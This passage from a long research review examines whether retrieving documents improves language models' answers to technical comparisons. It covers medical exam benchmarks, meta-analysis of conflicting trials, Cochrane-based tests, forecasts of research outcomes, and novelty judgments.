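| Reported effect | Up to 18 per cent better | Mostly within 1 to 2 points, in either direction |

The four corpora in the 2026 study were 16.2 million abstracts from PubMed, passages from medical textbooks, posts from the question site Yahoo Answers, and patients' questions with doctors' replies from the site HealthCareMagic. Each run gave the model the top five documents. On multiple-choice questions from medical exams and similar tests, the average accuracy in per cent was:

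| Model | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

The summary of "1 to 2 points" makes retrieval look better than these results do. Only 2 of the 20 results with retrieval are above the baseline, both by at most half a point. Twelve are more than 2 points below it, and Mistral 7B lost 7.1 points with PubMed. The source of the documents made little consistent difference. Two of the three small models did better with Yahoo Answers than with PubMed, which suggests they gained little from the better evidence.

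The open-ended results are closer to the summary, but they are weak evidence about verdicts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored them mainly with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's word sequence also appears in the model's answer. "Drug A lowers blood pressure more than drug B" and "drug B lowers blood pressure more than drug A" share seven of their nine words in order, so the second would score 78 out of 100 against the first, even though its verdict is the opposite. The best average ROUGE-L gain was 1.18 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with PubMed. Most of it came from BioASQ, a set of expert questions about biomedical research, where the score rose from 21.65 to 27.43.

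### What could reconcile the two results

Part of the gap may arise because the 18 per cent is a relative improvement. In that case, a model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy would rise to about 71 per cent, a gain of 11 percentage points.

The models' existing knowledge probably explains more. The 2026 models already answered 76 to 86 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so retrieval had little left to correct. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.8 to 80.9 per cent with PubMed, which resembles the earlier example, where the same retrieval lowered a strong model's score by 2 points and raised a weak one's by 10. The documents that slightly lowered Llama's score might have helped an older model.

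The type of question matters for the same reason. Exam questions mostly test settled textbook knowledge, which appears many times in training data. Questions about the result of a particular study are less familiar. Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a smaller test on PubMedQA, whose research questions take the answer yes, no or maybe and are the kind most similar to a technical comparison. They chose 100 questions for which another language model had judged that all four retrieval methods found enough information to answer. Without retrieval, the models got 38 to 46 per cent right. With BM25, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 41 to 66 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B from 41 to 58.

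The two Qwen models, however, gained nothing on the same questions. Qwen2.5 72B scored 38 per cent without retrieval and 35 to 38 per cent with it. Either it failed to use the evidence it was given, or the judging model was wrong about which passages were sufficient. The study measured only final answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers added 20 unrelated documents, nearly every model fell below its baseline, which is part of the wider problem of distractors.

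Nourbakhsh and colleagues emphasise model size as the explanation when they contrast their work with MIRAGE, and size accounts for some of the losses. The three models with 7 or 8 billion weights usually lost more from retrieval than the two larger ones. But size can't account for the 18 per cent, because the larger models in the 2026 study also gained almost nothing on exam questions. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are the same size but a generation apart, and they differ mainly in training, which supports the explanation based on prior knowledge.

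Prompting may have exaggerated the losses. In a separate experiment, Nourbakhsh and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt before the question. Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.89 per cent on the multiple-choice questions with one example and 10.06 per cent with ten. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so lost knowledge alone cannot explain the drop. The model probably lost track of the instructions and gave answers that the scoring did not accept. Five retrieved documents also make a prompt longer, so some of the "spoiled" answers in the main experiment may be failures of this kind.

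All five models in the 2026 study date from 2024. Newer models start from higher scores on medical exams, which leaves retrieval even less to add. Gemini Deep Research already scored close to the maximum on MedQA without searching. Newer models may also handle long prompts better, which would reduce the losses. Nourbakhsh and colleagues accept that stronger closed models might use evidence more effectively. The PubMedQA result is probably the better guide for a technical comparison, because retrieval helps most when the answer is a specific research finding that the model has not learned.

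### Two trials that disagree

Many comparisons have more than one published answer. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to look for contradictions between the claims in 93 randomly chosen biology papers and the rest of the literature. Based on a sample checked by experts, they estimated at least 1.64 genuine contradictions per paper. For example, one paper on bowel cancer linked high levels of a protein called LEF1 to longer survival, while a study published a year later linked them to shorter survival. A model that retrieves only one of these papers will give a confident answer that depends on which one it found.

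Weighing such studies takes some statistics. For example, two invented trials compare drugs A and B by the number of patients who had a stroke. A risk ratio below 1 means fewer strokes on A.

| | Strokes on A | Strokes on B | Risk ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 8 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.87 |
| Large trial | 1,020 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.94 to 1.10 |

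In the small trial, strokes fell by 60 per cent and the interval excludes 1, so its abstract would report a statistically significant benefit. The large trial found no benefit. A reader who counts trials would find one favouring A and one showing no difference.

A meta-analysis, the standard way to combine trials, gives each one a weight according to its precision. The calculation uses the logarithm of the risk ratio, whose variance is

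1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂

where a and b are the numbers of strokes in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. The variance is 0.155 for the small trial and 0.00158 for the large one. Each trial's weight is 1 divided by its variance, which gives about 6.5 and 633. The small trial therefore receives 1 per cent of the total weight. The combined risk ratio is 1.01, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.09, and the verdict is that the drugs do not differ.

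This method assumes that both trials estimate the same true effect, which looks doubtful because their results are so far apart. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to vary between trials and adds an estimate of that variation to each trial's variance. With the common DerSimonian–Laird estimate, the added variance is 0.36, much larger than either trial's own variance, so the weights become more equal, at 41 per cent for the small trial and 59 per cent for the large one. The combined ratio is now 0.69, but its interval runs from 0.28 to 1.71. The effect is therefore uncertain, and Drug A might cut strokes by 72 per cent or raise them by 71 per cent.

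Both calculations are correct given their assumptions, so a careful reviewer would ask why the trials differ. If the small one lost track of many patients, or its staff knew who was on which drug, the reviewer would put little trust in it and conclude that the drugs perform alike. If it enrolled patients with a different form of the disease, A might help only those patients. Small trials are also more likely to be published when their results are striking, which is another reason for caution.

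Retrieval can go wrong here even when every document it returns is accurate. If the search finds only the small trial, the model gets evidence of a significant benefit and nothing that contradicts it. If the search finds both trials, a model that gives them equal weight may report a conflict, although one has 50 times as many patients.

### Tests against systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and weighs them by an explicit method. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MedEvidence from 284 conclusions in 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit known for its reviews of medical evidence. Each question asks how an outcome compares between two treatments, so nearly every question is a technical comparison in the strict sense. The possible answers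 are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data.

The models received the studies that the reviewers had used, as full text where it was openly available and otherwise as abstracts. The researchers kept a question only if the studies with usable numbers carried at least 75 per cent of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. Because the models did not have to find the right papers, this design tests whether they can weigh them.

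DeepSeek V3 scored highest of 24 models, with 62.4 per cent, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4. The intervals are about ±6 points, so the order of these two is uncertain. Guessing among five answers would give 20 per cent. Models that reason at length before answering did not consistently do better, and increasing size helped little beyond 70 billion weights. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse. These results predate the strongest current models, which may well score higher.

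Some of the errors were in formatting rather than medicine. Many models often failed to answer in the required format, and OpenBioLLM 8B never used it. Even DeepSeek V3 lost a point on a question about cleaning newborns' umbilical cords because it put asterisks around its correct answer, "lower". Format does not explain most of the failures, though, since the models averaged only 58 per cent correct among answers in a valid format.

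The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference". They were also more accurate when reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, lack scepticism towards weak studies.

A study of school attendance during the COVID-19 pandemic compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case. The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect of daily testing on infections uncertain, because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got this question wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered that there was no difference, even though it had the full text, where these weaknesses were visible.

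All of them also incorrectly answered a question about methylphenidate, a stimulant, as a treatment for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. The published study found a significant improvement in the group taking the drug and a smaller, non-significant one in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. But a significant change in only one group does not establish a difference between the groups, and the Cochrane reviewers found no difference when they compared the groups directly. A model that repeats a paper's own summary will make this error even with good retrieval.

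However, the answer key labels a conclusion "no difference" when reviewers wrote that there was no significant difference, even though a small study can miss a real effect. The line between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" therefore depends partly on the reviewers' wording, and some of the models' confusion between the two may be reasonable.

### When the studies conflict

To study disagreement, Polzak and colleagues calculated how many of the studies behind each question supported the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 scored 92 per cent when all of them did and 41 per cent when none did. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers also used DeepSeek V3 to label the studies. A study counted as agreeing if the model gave the review's answer after reading that study alone, so full agreement means that the model had already answered correctly from each study separately.

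The 41 per cent is more informative. In those cases no single study led the model to the right answer, but when it saw all of them, it answered correctly twice as often as it would have by guessing. It may have combined the evidence to some extent, and it may also have reproduced the review's conclusion from its training data. Cochrane published these reviews between 2014 and 2024, so they could easily have been included.

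The individual answers show little sign that the models weighed the evidence systematically. One question was about the effect of drainage after surgery on lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can form when surgeons remove lymph nodes. DeepSeek V3 read one study as contradictory and another as showing no significant difference, and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the two studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that there was no difference. No model gave that answer. DeepSeek V3 made a similar error with three trials of a device that closes a hole in the heart to prevent strokes. All three found no significant benefit in their main analyses, but one found a benefit in a secondary analysis, and the model treated this as a reason for doubt. Sixteen of the 24 models answered that question correctly.

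More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. In a second set-up, the researchers told the models to act as Cochrane reviewers, summarise each study's design and population, and grade its evidence on a standard scale before answering. Five of the weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 per cent. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence in much the same way. Grading a study's design does not show a model how to combine two results, and the instructions did not ask for a meta-analysis.

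MedEvidence can't show how much the studies helped, because the models received them in every run. MedREQAL, an earlier set of 2,786 questions from Cochrane reviews, can't show this either, because Polzak and colleagues describe it as a test of recall without sources. Running the same questions with and without the studies would measure how much they help. It would also show how often reading one conflicting trial leads a model to abandon a correct consensus it learned in training.

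LABBench2 uses systematic reviews to test a narrower skill, judging which studies to leave out. Laurent and colleagues took 100 open-access reviews and wrote 150 questions about studies that the reviewers had excluded. Each question names the study and the research question, and asks why the reviewers considered the study unsuitable. The models receive no checklist of possible flaws, because real studies often have problems that a checklist doesn't anticipate. The models lacked this skill in the school-testing and methylphenidate cases, but the wording of the LABBench2 questions reveals that something is wrong with the study, a warning that a model doesn't get when it retrieves a flawed trial in ordinary use.

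## Comparisons that no one has yet run

When no study has compared two options, a search can return only indirect evidence, such as results for similar methods or for the same method in another setting. The model must then infer what those results imply for the new case. In most published tests, giving models such papers has changed forecast accuracy by a few points at most, sometimes for the worse. Accuracy has risen much more when researchers trained a model on the outcomes of past comparisons or showed it detailed records of closely related experiments.

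Forecasts are worth attempting because experiments take so much time. Expert researchers had spent an average of 103.4 hours implementing each unpublished idea in the smallest test by Wen and colleagues. At that rate, a team would need more than 5,000 hours to try fifty candidate variants of LoRA, so even a modestly accurate forecast could help it decide which to run first.

### Forecasting which research idea will win

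Wen and colleagues built their main test by extracting ideas and results from conference papers, and people then checked the pairs. The most common error they found was a reversed metric, where higher numbers were recorded as better when lower ones were. The final test has 1,585 pairs, all from papers published after the training cutoff of the base model, GPT-4.1.

To measure what papers add, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning on 600 pairs, with order-swap scoring, and varied only the material in its context: no papers, abstracts, or the filtered summaries of whole papers that their search agent produces.

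| Material given with the two ideas | Score | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No papers | 42.0% | | |
| Abstracts | 38.8% | −3.2 points | 1.1 |
| Summaries of whole papers | 53.0% | +11.0 points | 3.8 |

The last column divides the size of each change by its standard error, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), which is just under 3 points in both cases. Chance alone often produces a change of one standard error, so the loss with abstracts may not be real. Chance very rarely produces a change of nearly four standard errors. The formula treats the runs as independent, although they used the same pairs. A paired test could therefore be more precise, but it would need the number of verdicts that changed in each direction.

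The one visible effect of the abstracts was to bias the model towards the older idea in a pair. This is probably because older methods have had more time to appear in other papers' abstracts, so a search finds more about them, much of it favourable. Published methods tend to beat the older ones they are compared with, so this bias would reduce accuracy.

Even with the summaries, GPT-4.1 forecast poorly, and its score was within the margin of error of the 50 per cent that consistent guessing would earn. Some of the rise in its score may have come from more consistent verdicts. If its average accuracy over both orders had stayed at 55 per cent, a fall in the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts from 26 to 4 per cent would have raised its score from 42 to 53. The summaries clearly changed how the model answered, but they may have improved its judgement by much less than 11 points.

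Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs with known winners and combined it with the search agent. This system scored 77 per cent on the full test, while off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing, even with the same retrieval. On pairs from natural language processing, the system scored 64.4 per cent and the 25 human experts scored 48.9 per cent.

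Both systems receive the same papers in the comparison with o3, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of retrieval. The 600-pair test measures that effect, but in a model that had not learned from past outcomes. Neither result shows how much the papers help the fine-tuned system, which may benefit less from them.

The researchers also looked for superficial clues that the system might exploit. They repeatedly showed a language model a few ideas that the system preferred and a few that it rejected, and asked how the two groups differed. Of the 500 hypotheses this produced, they kept 289 that applied to between a quarter and three quarters of the pairs. On average, the system scored 81.3 per cent when the clue pointed to the winner and 68.5 per cent when it didn't. It seems to rely somewhat on such traits, including how complex or specialised an idea is, but its accuracy doesn't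 depend on them.

### Forecasting how a model will score on a new benchmark

In EvalCast, a test by Park and colleagues, models predict GPT-4's or GPT-4o's score, from 0 to 100, on a benchmark they know only from a description. The researchers collected 2,290 such results from the literature and measured the mean error (the average gap between predicted and real scores) and the correlation between the two.

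In the retrieval test, the forecasting model could search a preprint server up to four times per item. Each search returned at most two documents and never the papers the question was based on.

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error without search | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Mean error with search | 14.0 | 20.8 |
| Correlation without search | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with search | 0.73 | 0.31 |
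| Searches per item | 3.06 | 0.89 |

Search helped the stronger model slightly and harmed the weaker one. Predicting the average score for every benchmark gives an error of 21.4 on the results from 2023 and 2024, so Qwen3 with search was barely better than a constant guess. Qwen3 also searched less than once per item, and its queries were less varied. Park and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how well a model uses what it finds, and note that the documents were usually only moderately relevant. The prompt may also have contributed, since a model that searches has to alternate between reasoning and calling a tool, which a smaller model may do badly.

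The errors without search match those for the 2023–2024 results, so the search test probably used only that part of the data. GPT-5's training data may have included some of those papers, which would leave less for a search to add. But the gain was similar on the 79 results that the researchers collected just after publication, where GPT-5's error fell from 15.0 to 14.1 with its built-in web search.

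A model whose predictions are off by 14 points can still correctly order two benchmarks whose real scores differ by five, because errors on similar items often run in the same direction and cancel. For example, a model that predicts 60 and 65 when the real scores are 75 and 80 is 15 points off on both but still ranks them correctly. Park and colleagues tested this on pairs from the same paper that differed only in which part of the benchmark they covered. GPT-5 ordered far more than half of the pairs correctly, and an even larger share when the real gap was large.

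Qwen3's mean error was 4 to 5 points higher than GPT-5's, and its accuracy on these pairs was nearly 20 points lower. If the same ratio applied to search, lowering the error by 0.7 points would raise comparison accuracy by about 3 points. That is a rough guess, because the search test measured only error and correlation.

Papers would not obviously fix some of the remaining errors. Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest and found that in 34 per cent, the model had stayed too close to the score from random guessing, and in 32 per cent it had underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps of reasoning.

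The pattern reverses on questions about inertial confinement fusion, a method that compresses fuel until its atoms fuse. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), retrieval raised the score of Gemma 4, a smaller model, from 34.7 to 48.5 but barely changed GPT-5.4's, which was 63.2 without documents and 63.9 with them. Gemma improved because it made fewer serious physics errors, so the documents probably supplied facts that it lacked. When a model makes a forecast, no document contains the missing result, so the model has to extrapolate from related results, and a stronger model may do that better. This would explain why the weaker model gained in one study and lost in the other, but the studies differ in too many ways to establish it.

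### Background chosen by experts

When retrieval adds little, either the search found the wrong papers or the right papers did not help much. Sehwag and colleagues separated these possibilities in SciPredict by replacing search with background supplied by experts. Its 405 tasks come from experiments published after March 2025, and the background comes mostly from earlier studies that each experiment's paper cites. Because the experts already knew the outcome, their background is close to the best that retrieving indirect evidence could provide.

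The 15 models answered between 14 and 26 per cent of the questions correctly, and a separate group of human experts answered about 20 per cent correctly. These scores aren't comparable with those on pairs of ideas, because only 40 per cent of the questions are multiple choice. The rest ask for an explanation or for a number that must fall within an acceptable range.

The expert background raised every model's accuracy, by between 1.2 and 5.8 percentage points and by about 3 on average, which is roughly 12 more correct answers out of 405. For a 3-point gain from a baseline of 20 per cent, the gain formula gives (0.8 × h) − (0.2 × d) = 0.03, where h is the share of wrong answers corrected and d is the share of right answers spoiled. If the background spoiled no right answers, it corrected only 3.75 per cent of the wrong ones. If it spoiled one right answer in ten, it corrected 6.25 per cent.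 In both cases the great majority of wrong answers stayed wrong, even though the person who picked the background knew the outcome.

A gain that small could be chance for any single model. All 15 improved, which makes a real effect more likely, although they all answered the same questions with the same background.

The researchers then turned every background item into a question and, for each model, removed the items it could answer. Every model could answer more than 70 per cent of the questions, yet most did better with the full list than with only the unfamiliar items. Retrieval can therefore help a forecast without adding new information, by supplying relevant facts that the model could recall but might not otherwise use.

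Models were much worse than experts at choosing background. When Sehwag and colleagues had models write their own before answering, accuracy usually fell below the score with no background. Adding the models' background to the experts' list rarely improved on the list alone. A model that can't identify helpful facts may also write poor search queries, so a search agent would probably gain less than the 3 points gained from the experts' background.

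A language model that classified the errors found flawed reasoning in about 87 per cent of the wrong answers, so missing information was not the only obstacle. The models also could not tell which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 20 per cent of the time whatever confidence they reported, and the background did not change how confident they were. The human experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they considered most predictable. For a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip, knowing which predictions to trust matters more than a 3-point gain in accuracy.

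GPT-5's confidence was more informative in EvalCast. On the newly published results, its 23 most confident predictions had a mean error of 9.3, compared with 14.1 overall.

### Papers about a different experiment

Indirect evidence can also make forecasts worse. *Language Models as Tools for Research Synthesis and Evaluation* (Na and Almaatouq, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 211 experiments with public goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot that the organisers multiply and share equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. The experiments covered 20 configurations, which varied features such as the number of players and the information they could see.

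GPT-4 made predictions with and without papers from a set of 25 prominent papers on the subject. The papers generally made its predictions worse, especially when they changed the predictions a lot. No subset of the 25 significantly improved the predictions, and no feature of a paper predicted whether it would help.

The method included checks of whether the model could extract each paper's design and results, and whether its predictions moved in the direction the paper implied. These checks were meant to ensure that poor forecasts came from the literature and not from misreading it. The model predicted well when a paper's experimental design matched that of the experiment being forecast, and badly when the designs differed. A heading on the poster calls the papers "Internally Valid, Externally Invalid", meaning that a finding can be correct under the conditions tested and still mislead about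 others.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) explains why these games are so hard to forecast from papers. It finds that the effect of letting players pay to punish one another varies greatly with the conditions. To predict results in 20 new configurations, the study fitted statistical models to a first wave of its own experiments, which varied many conditions systematically, and compared the models' predictions with forecasts by 53 academics and 500 laypeople. It did not try to predict the results from published papers.

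Na and Almaatouq tested only GPT-4, which is now old, and list checks with other models and retrievers as future work. Their 211 experiments also share 20 configurations, so they provide less information than 211 independent tests would. Still, the fine-tuning team would face the same risk if its search found only one paper, which tested a new scaling rule for LoRA on a much larger model than RoBERTa-base.

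### Training on past outcomes

A model can also learn about past results during training. Mule and colleagues collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, where researchers post their scores on shared benchmarks, and used them to train models with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. One version learned only to name the winner of each pair. Another learned to write out its reasoning first, through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. No version received any papers when it made a forecast.

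The table shows accuracy in per cent under order-swap scoring, where guessing afresh each time would earn 25.

| Model | Leaderboard pairs (869) | Pairs from other fields (705) | Pairs from conference papers (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
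| GPT-5 at high reasoning effort | 61.1 | 46.0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 with retrieval | – | – | 51.4 |

The small model looks best in the first column of scores. Mule and colleagues made sure that no idea appeared in both the training and test sets, but both sets draw on the same leaderboards and years, so the model could learn what tends to win on a particular benchmark. The second test removes that advantage by using leaderboards from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, with results from 2024 or later. On this test, the trained models did only about as well as GPT-5. The gap between 49.1 and 46.0 is within the margin of error, which is about ±4 points even if the pairs were independent.

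The last column uses pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied. The small model beat GPT-4.1 with retrieval by 16 points, although it had no access to papers and had never trained on this kind of pair. Mule and colleagues describe the 51.4 as a score with retrieval, which may also help explain why it is so much higher than the 42.0 that GPT-4.1 scored alone on the 600 pairs.

Wen and colleagues' complete system scored 77 per cent on what appears to be nearly the same test, about ten points more than the small model. It uses retrieval, but it also has a much larger base model and training pairs from the same kind of source as the test, so the retrieved papers probably account for only part of the difference.

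A model trained on outcomes judges from its weights, so readers have no sources to check, as they would with retrieved papers. Its written reasons may not help either. The version that did best on the conference pairs often gave shallow justifications, and it sometimes preferred an idea as "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

### Records of related experiments

Two studies from October 2026 gave models indirect evidence in a more useful form than papers. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 records of real experiments on building and running language models, which used 171,862 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each record describes a starting set-up, one or more changes to it, and the resulting gain or loss. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a few dozen to several hundred of these records in its context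 and asked it to predict the effect of changes that the records did not include.

The predictions were scored with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the changes matches the real one and 0 when the two are unrelated. The "similar changes" column shows the results of nearest neighbours, a simple statistical method that predicts the result of a new change from the recorded results of the changes most like it.

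| What the experiments tried to improve | Records | Untried changes | Claude, no records | Similar changes | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small text model | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Teaching mathematics to a small model | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Training a model to write code | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
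| Making a model run faster | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The average rose from 0.506 to 0.774. A formula for normally distributed data gives the equivalent share of pairs in the right order, where ρ is the Spearman correlation:

share = 1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(2 × sin(πρ/6))

By this estimate, the model would choose the better of two changes about 68 per cent of the time without records and 79 per cent with them. This 11-point gain is far larger than the gain from expert background in SciPredict.

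Some of it may come from near repetition. If the records contain one learning rate and the test uses a slightly different one, the model can almost look up the answer. The strong result in the first row, for similar changes, suggests that this happens.

In a stricter test, the researchers took five small text models in turn and gave Claude 244 records of experiments on the other four, after removing near-duplicates of the changes it had to predict. This is closer to what a literature search provides, since published results usually come from someone else's set-up. The correlation still rose for all five models, and the average went from 0.628 to 0.729, or from about 72 to 77 per cent of pairs ordered correctly by the same formula. The lowest result was for Marin, where the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.50 and the records did not help Claude pick the best candidates.

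Results from other models can mislead the simpler similar-changes method, as happened with Muon, an optimiser (a rule for updating a model's weights during training). Changes involving Muon had mostly helped the other models, so the method predicted that a variant of Muon would also help Nanochat, a small open-source model. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude, without any records, had predicted almost exactly how much worse. Published gains carry the same risk, because each paper measures its gain against its own baseline. If a paper reports that a method improves accuracy by 2 points, that is not evidence of a gain in a system that already includes the method.

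Wang and colleagues also compared records with other ways of improving the forecasts. Among the 13 language models they tried on the first task in the table, the weakest with records reached 0.64, above the 0.62 that the best reached without them. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89, so the model lacked information more than reasoning ability here.

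Records probably work better than papers for several reasons. Every record within a set-up measures its result against the same baseline and states exactly what changed. Records also include failures, which papers often leave out, so a model can learn what doesn't work. A paper on a related method may report one number from one setting, and its abstract may omit even that. The gap between abstracts and full summaries in the 600-pair test fits this explanation, but that test did not examine which details mattered.

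Researchers may be able to bring papers closer to this form. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether models can predict the course of a training run, retrieves past runs with similar configurations from a database. It also cites work by Jansen and others in which theories distilled from the literature predicted later results better than a model's parametric knowledge alone. The fine-tuning team would collect the settings and results of every LoRA scaling experiment into one table and give the model that instead of a stack of papers.

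Records from another setting help less when a model has to propose changes as well as rank them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to training recipes and then ran the experiments. They measured the change in how well the resulting model predicted text, in thousandths of a bit per byte. The small model Qwen3.8-27B's proposals made predictions worse by 7.94 on average without records and better by 4.04 with 300 records in its context. When the records did not cover the family of models in the task, they made almost no difference. The average change went from 3.53 to 2.97 for Qwen and from 20.19 to 21.63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

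The same study found that evidence can become outdated as soon as people act on forecasts based on it. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen to propose better changes, using GPT-6 Sol with 100 records in its context to predict the gain from each proposal. Early in training, GPT-6 Sol ranked 72 per cent of pairs of proposals correctly. By the end, with the same 100 records, it ranked only 37 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing, because training had pushed Qwen towards the proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated.

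For example, the predictor wrongly predicted that a change to Nanochat's optimiser would help, when it did harm. By the middle of training, that change accounted for 79 per cent of the proposals for Nanochat. In a parallel run, the researchers periodically tested the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records. The share fell to 8 per cent, and the predictor kept ordering between 61 and 69 per cent of pairs correctly. A team that relies on a fixed set of papers to choose its next experiments could also drift towards bad ideas, because it will tend to select those that the papers make look better than they are.

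## Comparing the novelty and merit of research proposals

Expert opinion is the standard for judging which of two proposals is more original or better deserves funding, so a model's accuracy is how often it agrees with particular experts. Those experts also disagree with one another. If a second expert agrees with the first on three quarters of the pairs, a model that does the same is about as good as the second expert, and a much higher score may only mean that the model has learned the first expert's habits.

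Experts who compare proposals consider at least whether anyone has already done the work (novelty), whether the method would work and the planned experiments could show it (soundness), and which project is the better use of effort (worth). A literature search informs each of these judgments differently.

Suppose the fine-tuning team has two proposals. Proposal A is a schedule for changing the learning rate, and proposal B is a new way of storing the changes to the weights. A search finds a 2016 paper that describes A's schedule and reports one successful test on a tiny network. Nobody seems to have repeated the test.

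The 2016 paper shows that A's idea is ten years old, so A is not novel. The paper is weak evidence that A is sound, because the schedule worked once in a very different setting. It provides almost no evidence about whether A is worth doing, which depends on the team's situation. If the test would take two days and might halve the training bill, A could be the better project, while B may be original only because nobody needed it. A model that equates originality with merit would choose B after reading the 2016 paper, so retrieval would make its judgment of worth less accurate even though it improved its judgment of novelty.

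Even on novelty, a search is better at finding a precedent than at ruling one out, because the precedent may use different words. Suppose half of all proposals have a precedent, and the search finds it 60 per cent of the time. When the search finds nothing, the probability that the proposal is new is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71 per cent.

### Novelty

Lin, Peng and Fang (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, compared language models' judgments of novelty with and without retrieval. Their benchmark, SchNovel, has 15,000 pairs of papers from six fields. The papers in each pair come from the same field and were published two to ten years apart, and the model chooses the more novel one from their titles and abstracts. The benchmark always counts the later paper as correct, on the assumption that later work is more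 novel, and no expert judged the pairs.

Their retrieval method, RAG-Novelty, searches a collection of 12,000 abstracts per field for those most similar to each paper, and the model then scores the paper's novelty from 0 to 10. The prompt also tells the model to average the dates of the retrieved papers and to treat a later average as a sign of novelty. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in per cent. The middle column shows results for the prompt that RAG-Novelty was built from, which asks the model to reflect on its answer but supplies no retrieved papers.

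| Field | No retrieval | RAG-Novelty | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 65 | 72 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| Physics | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| Quantitative biology | 56 | 65 | 9 |
| Quantitative finance | 57 | 73 | 16 |
| Statistics | 63 | 68 | 5 |

The average gain is about 7 points. The gain over the strongest method without retrieval, which takes the majority vote of ten answers, is between 1 and 13 points.

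These gains may have little to do with novelty. An abstract from 2013 mostly resembles other abstracts from around that time, so the average date of the retrieved papers is a rough estimate of the paper's own date, and the date determines the right answer. The method could therefore score well by dating papers, without judging whether either contains a new idea, which is close to leakage. A routine 2023 paper that copies a 2013 method would count as the more novel of the two. Mathematics showed the smallest gain, and Lin, Peng and Fang suggest that slower progress in the field may partly explain its weak results. Slow progress would also make abstracts harder to date.

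*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026), which tests whether measures of novelty behave as they should, supports this reading. An adapted version of RAG-Novelty passed 9 of 10 checks that vary the time window. It passed only 1 of 10 checks in which the earlier literature apparently overlaps more and more with the paper, so that its novelty should fall step by step. Two other measures passed all ten of these overlap checks.

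Other systems look for precedents more directly. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva et al., 2025) describes a 2025 system by Shahid et al. that retrieves related work and classifies an idea's novelty with a brief reason. It also describes a system by Afzal et al. that assesses the novelty of whole papers. According to *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026), RINoBench, a 2026 benchmark by Schopf and Färber, uses expert labels and gives the model related works along with each idea. If every question includes those works, the scores measure how well a model reads them but not how much they improve its judgments.

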